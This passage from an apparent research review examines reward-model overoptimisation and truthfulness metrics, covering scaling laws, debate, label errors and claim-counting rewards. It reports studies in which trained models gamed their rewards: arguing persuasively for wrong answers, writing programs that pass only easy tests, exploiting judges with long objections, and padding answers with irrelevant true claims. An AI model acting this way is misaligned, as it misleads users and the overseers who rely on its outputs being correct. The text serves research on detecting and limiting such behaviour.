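The k rounds thus add b·d·ln k to the gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it, and they expected it to fail for large k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation shrank from round to round in simulations with a gold reward model, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

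### Methods without a separate reward model

Some popular training methods never build a reward model, so it is not obvious that they have a proxy to overoptimise. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers labelled by which one people preferred and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In effect, the policy π serves as its own reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer y is β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where β sets how strongly the method discourages movement away from the starting policy π₀.

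Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one. Again, it generally rose and then fell as KL increased. Models with a loose limit on KL often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so even one full pass could be too long.

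Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a formula quadratic in KL. A formula quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. These two curves nearly coincide around the peak and separate far beyond it, so these data provide little evidence of how quickly the gain would disappear under much heavier pressure.

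The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, whereas the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. In these methods one model serves as both policy and proxy, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies are more robust. The result is therefore compatible with their finding that the policy's size hardly moves the peak.

The overoptimisation happens because the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where one person preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody compared the third with anything. The training loss only requires the policy to treat the first two answers alike. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this requirement, and so does one that always gives the third. In a small simulated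 task, all three methods moved probability to sequences that appeared in no comparison. If the answers were factual claims, the third could be a fabrication that no labeller had read.

As with the story judges, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately each model's implicit reward predicted people's preferences and how good its summaries were.

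### How much pressure a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how a and b change with the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one for the best achievable gain. Their rule combines the two limits given earlier, σ√(2K) for a KL budget of K nats and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) for M comparisons. Here σ is the standard deviation of response quality and p is the share of responses relevant to a question.

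The KL part of their bound starts from a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average under the new policy is at most K + ln E₀[e^f], where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's quality exceeds the mean, for any positive t. Since quality is normal and the starting policy chooses without any knowledge of it, the logarithm comes to t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

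gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the data part, no policy can beat one that always picks the best of the relevant responses that the comparisons cover, of which there are at most about 2pM. The same calculation, applied to the maximum of that many normal variables, puts ln(1 + 2pM) in the place of K. Together the two parts give

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

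The formula expresses data and pressure in the same unit. More pressure can raise quality further while K is smaller than ln(1 + 2pM), but once K is larger, only more data can raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like ln(pM), because slower growth wastes information and faster growth risks overoptimisation.

By this rule, a hundred times as much data allows ln 100, or about 4.6, more nats of KL. For best-of-n, KL is close to ln n − 1 once n is large, so following the rule means raising n in proportion to the number of comparisons. Suppose one response in a hundred is relevant. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling on the gain stops rising at 8.7 nats, where it is 4.2σ. With 30 million, it stops at 13.3 nats and 5.2σ, so a hundred times as much labelling raises the ceiling by about a quarter.

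The size of the budget is less certain than its growth, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. If one response in a thousand is relevant, the 300,000 comparisons support 6.4 nats instead of 8.7. The 8.7 nats is also only the point where the upper bound on the gain flattens, and a real policy may stay well below that bound. To show that good results are attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among √(2M) responses. The gain they can guarantee from it grows only until K reaches ln(p√(2M)), which is 2.0 nats in the example. They describe the two bounds on the gain as within a factor of √2 of each other, but that holds only when M is so large that p hardly matters.

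The theorem explains a plateau but does not prove that quality later declines. It limits what the best possible policy could gain, and a higher K never lowers that limit. Overoptimisation cannot occur in the construction that attains the guaranteed gain, because the proxy there is the expected quality of each response given all the comparisons, and any policy's average score under such a proxy equals its average true quality. The decline in Gao's curves must come from the way real proxies differ from this ideal, for instance by giving confident high scores to responses unlike any in their training data. The theorem therefore gives more support to the first half of the advice, that a budget much below ln(pM) may waste information, than to the warning about going above it.

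Aouad and colleagues followed Gao's design on a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to chatbot questions. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n with each proxy.

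With exact labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, too close to separate the two logarithmic forms for that proxy, but √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the variation explained by √(ln M) fell to around 95%. The relationship held even though the gold scores were visibly skewed on the four questions they checked for normality.

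These fits are good, but they are for the height of the peak. A pressure budget depends on the KL at which the gold score peaks, and Aouad and colleagues report no similar fit for that. They also trained no policies. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of the same 8,192 responses that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and found the same pattern with both. Both methods only choose among those responses, so the fits may not hold for real reinforcement learning.

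### Why a preference curve is not a truth curve

In all of these experiments the gold measure is preference, which in most cases is predicted by another model. Raychev's gold judge learned from Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79% of them on stories it had not seen. Such a measure can rank a false answer above a true one. One of Gao's test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an account of how potholes let water damage passing vehicles, and the gold model scored this wrong answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues print the example to show that single questions do not follow the smooth average, and one example doesn't show how often the gold model made this kind of mistake.

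The constants do not carry over between proxies either. They changed with the proxy's size and training data within a single set of experiments, and Raychev's two kinds of judge produced different curves even with the same size and gold judge. A developer with a claim checker or a lie detector can use the general shape of Gao's curves as a hypothesis, but would have to measure a and b again, which requires answers with trustworthy truth labels.

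Suppose the gold score in the invented example is the sum of a truth part, 0.4d − 0.2d², and a style part, 0.6d − 0.05d². The sum is d − 0.25d², the curve in the table, which peaks at 4 nats. The truth part alone peaks at 1 nat, or about best-of-6, and by 4 nats its gain has fallen back to zero. If a developer stopped at the peak of the gold score, all of the improvement would come from style, and the answers would be no truer than the starting policy's.

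## Experiments that check optimised answers against known truths

To isolate the truth part of such a curve, an experimenter needs questions with settled answers. These answers can serve as the gold measure if they depend on the facts rather than on how convincing an answer sounds, and if their errors are unrelated to the proxy's.

### Which labels can serve as a gold measure

The easiest labels to obtain are reference answers, such as the final number of a mathematics problem, an entry in a trivia database, or the tests that a program has to pass. For longer answers, agreeing with the reference is not always the same as being correct, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) asks benchmark designers to specify which of the two their labels record. A model might give the right answer and add a true detail that the reference lacks. Even a highly capable grader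 may count that detail as a hallucination if it checks only for agreement.

Other experiments use a text that the evaluator cannot see or has no time to read. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, labelled by people who read the passages without a time limit. An experimenter can give an evaluator only three minutes with a passage, or only a few quotations from it, and still know the right answer. This imitates a situation that worried Evans and colleagues, in which a model knows more than the person checking it.

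When no single text settles a question, experts have to check the facts, and their labels are not always reliable. *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with long research reports, calls one-off expert labels "fragile". Checking such a report means combining evidence from many sources. Few people are qualified to do this, and even they overlook things.

All of these labels test truthfulness more directly than a second preference model does, because a persuasive style can raise scores from both preference models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges got high scores from a separate gold-standard judge by producing adversarial outputs, which also scored well on a common chatbot benchmark. Checking against an answer key with "sponge" as the correct answer would have shown that the potholes answer to Gao's riddle was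 wrong. But answer keys exist only for questions someone has already answered, and developers most need a metric for unanswered ones.

### Human approval before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both human approval and correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The experiment is now dated, since its two models had only about 7 billion parameters and belong to a much earlier generation.

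In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and another on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, but counted as correct only if it passed every test. Problems had 34 tests on average. For 250 questions per task, paid evaluators judged the model's outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program.

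| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators did not become lazier either. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the resulting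 model misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than the training method.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how typical that reward was. Their reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious faults in the code for the question-answering task. The reward models never received the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. The policy received a truncated passage that, by GPT-4o's assessment, lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases.

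Using the original set-up, Chandna and colleagues also found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy with a longer context, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer policy but again left out part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text seems to explain why the original model failed to improve, but the slight decline may also depend on the older model or its prompts.

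Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their results make the original experiment weak evidence of how much optimisation pressure a decent metric could absorb. A reward model without access to the passage has almost no information about which answer is right, so its *a*, the constant for the initial gain, would be close to zero for truth.

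The evaluators' extra errors are harder to dismiss, because the evaluators had the passage. Optimising against a reward model that could not check the facts produced arguments that also misled people who could check them, at least when those people had only three minutes. In the programming task, the model's output was limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read programs that evaluators struggled with. The size of the effect on evaluators in that task is therefore also uncertain.

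### Debate and consultancy

Wen and colleagues compared two points, before and after training. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested levels of optimisation pressure in between, using models such as GPT-4-Turbo that are also now outdated. They used hard QuALITY questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. The judge could not see the story each question was about. In consultancy, one model that could see the story argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two copies of a model argued for opposing answers. In both set-ups, the models could show the judge quotations that a program had checked against the story.

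For each argument, the model wrote several versions, and another model without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The judge's accuracy in consultancy fell as the researchers raised the number of versions. In debate, more persuasive models led to higher accuracy. With best-of-16 selection and GPT-4-Turbo in every role, the judge was right 76% of the time in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time in the same three conditions.

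A little algebra shows why the two set-ups can respond so differently. Suppose the judge accepts a consultant's answer with probability c when it is right and w when it is wrong. Since half of the assigned answers are right,

accuracy = ½·c + ½·(1 − w) = ½ + ½·(c − w).

Suppose optimisation raises the consultant's win rate from 80% to 90% when it argues for the correct answer, and from 60% to 80% when it argues for the wrong one. The judge's accuracy then falls from 60% to 55%. Khan and colleagues found this pattern, with selection helping consultants more when they argued for wrong answers than for correct ones. They suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

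In debate, only the difference between the two sides matters. If D is the gap in Elo rating between a debater arguing for the right answer and one arguing for the wrong answer, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A technique that adds 100 points to both debaters' ratings leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy is 64% when the debater arguing for the correct answer leads by 100 points, and 76% when the lead is 200 points. In the experiment, this lead widened as the debaters became more persuasive.

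The same figures show how well each set-up would work as a reward. At 54% accuracy, c exceeds w by only 8 percentage points, so a consultant free to choose its answer would gain little approval by choosing the right one. At 76% accuracy, the debater with the right answer wins 52 percentage points more often than its opponent. The researchers did not test this directly, because they assigned the answers and optimised only the arguments.

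The judge's tendency to accept whatever the consultant argued also partly explains the consultancy result. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If c and w average 0.9, accuracy cannot exceed 60%, so even a good consultant could help only a little. A follow-up paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), calibrated the judge and trained the debaters. According to the talk, debate was then the only set-up in which stronger models made the judge significantly more accurate.

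The benefit is less clear beyond QuALITY. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covers more tasks and finds that stronger debaters raise accuracy only slightly and less consistently. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. On code and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

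### Accuracy curves from 2026

In more recent experiments the policy chooses its own answer, and the experimenters compare that answer with a key. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), took 50 solutions per question from a strong model, had a weaker judge score them, and calculated what best-of-n would select. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), drawing n with replacement selects the one at rank r with probability

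(r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. Adding up the probabilities of the correct solutions gives the accuracy at any n without new samples.

On programming problems, selecting from 20 draws instead of one made the judge accept the selected solutions more often, but their accuracy fell. On visual puzzles, the same selection with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 points. Best-of-20 selection applies at most about 2 nats of pressure by the usual formula, so even very light pressure was too much for the programming problems. Adding a critic removed the decline on those problems, and optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference.

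These curves are based on little data. The main experiments covered 28 questions in three domains, chosen from those the model answered correctly less than 60% of the time. At n = 20, the top-ranked of a question's 50 solutions gets a third of the total weight, so a single lucky or unlucky solution can change that question's result considerably.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. When the judge alone supplied the reward, accuracy on new problems, measured against an answer key, peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although the reward continued to rise. The judge's verdicts also became less and less correlated with correctness. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, accuracy reached 77.3%.

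When a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for the rest of training. This recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The critic worked only when the length of its objections was limited. In early runs without limits, it learned to win with long-winded objections that exploited the judge's preference for length.

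With a weaker judge, accuracy peaked sooner and fell faster, but adding a rebuttal after the critique nearly closed the gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates under optimisation pressure may matter more for accuracy than how good it is at the start. Raychev's results with story judges had suggested the same.

Kenton's curves are plotted against training steps, which makes it hard to compare the optimisation pressure in the two conditions. The debate runs used a quarter of the other condition's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. The debate policy had therefore probably moved less from its starting point after the same number of steps, which may explain some of its apparent stability. It does not explain the higher peak. Kenton's team describes more mixed results from a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy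 rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The largest experiment on ordinary factual questions kept optimisation pressure fixed. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either answered a short question or said "I don't know". Each run lasted 120 steps with the same KL penalty, but nearly everything else varied, including the grader and its strictness.

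An overall average can miss a large failure on one kind of question, even when the answer key is good. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. A model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. Overall, though, models trained with strict judges refused about as many questions they had previously got right as models trained with equally frequent random rejections (25.5 against 26.6 per hundred new questions), because they refused less on other kinds of question.

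Few experiments plot a full curve of how correctness changes as optimisation pressure increases. Arcadia's and Kenton's experiments do this for code, puzzles and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Khan's curves show how accurate the judge was about assigned answers. None plots the accuracy of freely written factual answers against KL, the curve a developer of a truthfulness metric would most want.

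### What label errors hide

Answer keys also contain errors, and their effect depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose a label is wrong with probability e, whatever the answer. If a share p of the answers is truly correct, the measured accuracy is

m = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the labels misjudge the same share e of right and wrong answers, the measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.1, a fall from 80% to 75% is measured as a fall from 74% to 70%. If the labels instead accept a share α of wrong answers and reject a share β of right ones, the multiplier is 1 − α − β. As long as these error rates stay constant and α + β is below 1, the measured accuracy curve is flatter than the true one but peaks at the same place.

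Label errors of this sort are tolerable. Yue and Vance counted an answer as right if either the answer key or an audit by another model accepted it, and human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of items. If the remaining 7% were all label errors, and right and wrong answers were equally likely to be mislabelled, a 5-point fall in accuracy would still appear as a 4.3-point fall.

The calculation fails when the error rates change during optimisation, as they will if training makes a false answer more common and both the gold labels and the proxy accept it. In the example below, true accuracy always falls by 5 points. The labels in the last two rows are correct except on one kind of false answer, which the starting policy gives 2% of the time.

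| Labels | Measured before | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80% | 75% |
| Random errors, e = 0.1 | 74% | 70% |
| Shared error, false answer rises from 2% to 7% | 82% | 82% |
| Shared error, false answer rises from 2% to 12% | 82% | 87% |

In the third row the loss is invisible, and in the fourth it looks like an improvement, because the false answer has also replaced other wrong answers that the labels rejected. Yet these labels would have looked better in a check before training, since they were wrong on only 2% of answers, compared with 10% for the random ones.

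If the hurried evaluators in Wen's experiment had supplied the gold labels, the results would have shown gains of 6 to 14 points, even though correctness barely changed. The difference could be seen only by using the full set of tests and readers who had no time limit.

A second model is a poor safeguard for the same reason. Yue and Vance compared judges from four laboratories and found that when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Under a majority vote of five judges, the trained models lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. More human annotators may not help either, because most people misjudge some claims in the same way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates these errors, which come from the claim itself, from those that come from a particular annotator or a momentary lapse. Averaging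 over more people removes only the last two kinds.

Faulty labels are common enough to matter. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated correctness labels were often wrong, and that its researchers dropped several datasets because of poor answer quality, including APPS, the source of Wen's programming problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) cleans up fact-checking benchmarks by having language models grade every example and people re-examine those where at least one model disagrees with the label. This finds many mistakes without people having to re-examine every example, but they never see an example if the label and all the models are wrong in the same way. If the proxy is a similar model, those are the errors most likely to hide a loss of accuracy. To find them, someone has to check a random sample of the examples where all the models agreed with the label,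 using evidence that neither the labellers nor the models had.

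## Rewards that count supported claims and citations

A claim checker compares claims with outside evidence, so developers can use it on biographies, explanations and other long texts that have no reference answer. But its score only reflects how many claims a source supports. A model can raise that score by adding easy statements, saying very little or declining to answer, none of which leaves the user better informed.

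### From an answer to a score

The best-known claim checker, *FActScore* (2023), splits an answer into atomic facts, each containing one piece of information. A language model then labels each fact as supported or unsupported by a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. An answer with 8 supported facts out of 10 scores 0.8.

Each step can miss something. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a fact is never debatable, every fact is equally important, and the source's contents never conflict or overlap. With equal weights, a wrong middle name in a surgeon's biography lowers the score as much as an invented manslaughter conviction.

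Some sentences contain nothing to check, such as advice or opinion. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticise *FActScore* and a later checker, SAFE, for treating every claim as verifiable. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines these as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details of time and place that a reader needs to identify it. But when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In one biography, VeriScore double-counted the claim that a woman was a community leader. In another, it counted bare song titles as supported claims.

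The search can miss the evidence for a true claim, and the model that checks the claim against the evidence can misjudge it even when the evidence is good. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three such models by removing the evidence sentence most relevant to a claim and recomputing the score. The more the score changed, the more often the original verdict had agreed with human labels. When the score barely changed, the model had probably relied on the claim's wording or on an irrelevant passage.

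The last step combines the labels. *FActScore* acknowledges that its score measures precision (the share of claims that are supported) but not recall, so a model can raise it by answering less often or stating fewer facts. VeriScore adds a measure of recall. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains, it combines precision P and recall R into

F1 = 2PR/(P + R), with R = min(1, S/K),

where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number expected in that domain, set to a median over the models under comparison.

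With K = 20, an answer that makes one supported claim scores only 0.10, so very short answers no longer score well. But an answer with 12 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.60, and adding eight true but irrelevant statements raises it to 0.83. SAFE drops irrelevant claims, but according to Amatya and colleagues, Song and colleagues argued that this step also removes many verifiable ones. VeriScore has no such step. VeriScore's F1 also depends on which other models are in the comparison. One set of biographies scored 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29.

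### Padding a reward made of supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore's labels as a reward for reinforcement learning. Their reward is

S/(1 + T) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·B,

where T is the number of all claims, and B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The first term stands for factual precision, the second for detail and the third for relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

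The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also changes which answers score best. At a fixed precision P, the first term equals P·T/(1 + T), which rises with the number of claims T.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Ordinary answer | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.727 |
| Twice as long, same precision | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.762 |
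| Ordinary answer plus ten true but irrelevant claims | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.857 |

Lengthening an answer at the same precision has a limited effect, because the term can never exceed P. Adding easy claims has a larger one. Suppose the next claim has probability p of being supported. The expected value of the first term after adding it is (S + p)/(T + 2), which is greater than S/(T + 1) exactly when

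p > S/(T + 1).

Adding a claim therefore raises the term's expected value whenever the claim's chance of support exceeds the term's current value. For the ordinary answer in the table, that threshold is 73%, so adding a difficult claim with a 50% chance lowers the expected value, even if that claim is what the user wanted to know. The detail term lowers this threshold. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, a claim with a 65% chance is worth adding.

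Chen and colleagues saw this kind of padding in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To measure the problem, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

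| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Factual term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Factual and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Factual and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

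With the factual term alone, precision rose by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term improved both factual figures but lowered this win rate, because the model added general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. Increasing the weight on detail then brought the win rate below 50% again.

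The model's answers became shorter before reinforcement learning began. To prepare the model, Chen and colleagues drew ten answers to each training question and trained it on the one with the highest precision. This imitates best-of-10 sampling, which applies about 1.4 nats of optimisation pressure by the usual formula. Precision rose by 10.9 points, while supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The same stage also taught the model to reason before answering, so the selection may not explain the whole drop.

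No human checked these results. For the final test, the researchers used the original VeriScore models instead of the ones that had supplied the reward, so the results are some evidence that the trained model did not merely exploit one verifier's quirks. But both versions count irrelevant and repeated claims, so the proxy and the gold measure share these errors.

### Five methods on one benchmark

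In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent comparison of five methods for training models to be more factual, including Chen's. FLAME uses direct preference optimisation on answers ranked by the share of supported claims. FactAlign trains on labels that mark whole answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions. KnowRL rewards declining to answer, while FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer and adds the estimate to the prompt.

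They trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same four datasets. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions. VeriScore graded 495 biographies, and answers to the 253 fact-seeking instructions in Alpaca-Fact, using ten web search results per claim.

| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA right | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Precision counting only relevant support |
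|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Chen's method | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Almost no gains were significant. FAITH's biographies had significantly higher precision once irrelevant claims no longer counted, but they averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. Under the same filter, Chen's method increased F1 on biographies by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when the experimenters raised K from 20 to 23.

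FAITH's precision also depends heavily on how empty answers are scored. On the Alpaca-Fact instructions, it is 10% if an answer without claims scores zero, and 78% if such answers are left out of the average. Biographies shrank from 274 words to three because the model was first trained to imitate short reference answers, not because of the reward, and reinforcement learning left them at three. Under Chen's method, almost all of the fall in TruthfulQA accuracy also came before reinforcement learning, by which point accuracy was already down to 23.6%. These losses are therefore little evidence of how much pressure either reward can absorb.

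Amatya and colleagues define filler as claims that are supported but irrelevant. Between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained filler under every method except FAITH, where only one did. Filtering for relevance lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the models that wrote long answers. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the model trained with Chen's reward exploits it by producing filler.

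Their data support only half of that conclusion. The reward rises with the number of filler claims in an answer, but training did not clearly produce more of them. Under Chen's method, 36% of biographies contained filler, which is the bottom of the range. After training, the average number of irrelevant supported claims fell from 1.4 to 1.1 per biography and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 on Alpaca-Fact. Chen's own ablation, where the win rate fell as the claim count rose, is better evidence that training exploits the gap.

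Amatya and colleagues also repeated each experiment in something close to its original setting. None reproduced in full.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography score over ordinary training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FactAlign | Change in F1 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy, refusals excluded | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
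| Chen's method | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Chen's method | Alpaca-Fact precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision, without its retrieval stage | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Some of the gaps have ordinary explanations. The FactAlign rerun used a small model and left out part of the training data, and the original released FactAlign model did beat its starting point, by 2.7 points. The reproduction of Chen's method ran for 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80, so it can neither confirm nor refute a result from a run that raised the reward a great deal.

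The common benchmark has the same weakness. It covers one 8-billion-parameter model and four English datasets, with smaller training budgets than the original papers. It also trains each method only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. It does show that the published gains are not easy to reproduce. It is still unknown whether they would appear with ten times the training, and whether filler would grow with them.

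### Human checks on the checker

Amatya and colleagues also tested VeriScore itself. Two of them independently labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, using the retrieved evidence and without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether web evidence supported a claim, and VeriScore matched them in 84% of the cases where they agreed.

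The two readers confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates held for the untrained model's biographies, where VeriScore accepts 35% of the claims, the evidence would support about 57% of them. VeriScore would then be rejecting 40% of the supported claims and accepting about 2% of the others. By the earlier formula for uneven label errors, a true gain of ten points would appear as less than six. This estimate is rough, because the sample was balanced across labels and the rates leave out claims on which the readers disagreed. Still, it suggests that the benchmark could miss a modest real improvement.

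The 97% is encouraging for a developer who trains on VeriScore, but it comes from models that had hardly been optimised against the metric. Heavier optimisation could make wrong acceptances much more common than the current 3%. Wrong rejections also affect training, because an obscure true claim lowers the reward when a search fails to confirm it. A model trained this way should drift towards well-documented facts without necessarily becoming more accurate about obscure ones.

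The choice of evidence changed the scores more than any training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. The order of the methods also changed. Chen's method scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against the web, but significantly above it when checked against Wikipedia.

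### A reward for citations

Counting citations takes less work than checking claims, but it is a weaker test of truthfulness. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that combined the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, but ignored correctness. After 476 training steps, text that looked like a citation had increased from 0.056 to 0.609 instances per answer. Since the reward combined three features, the experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding citations.

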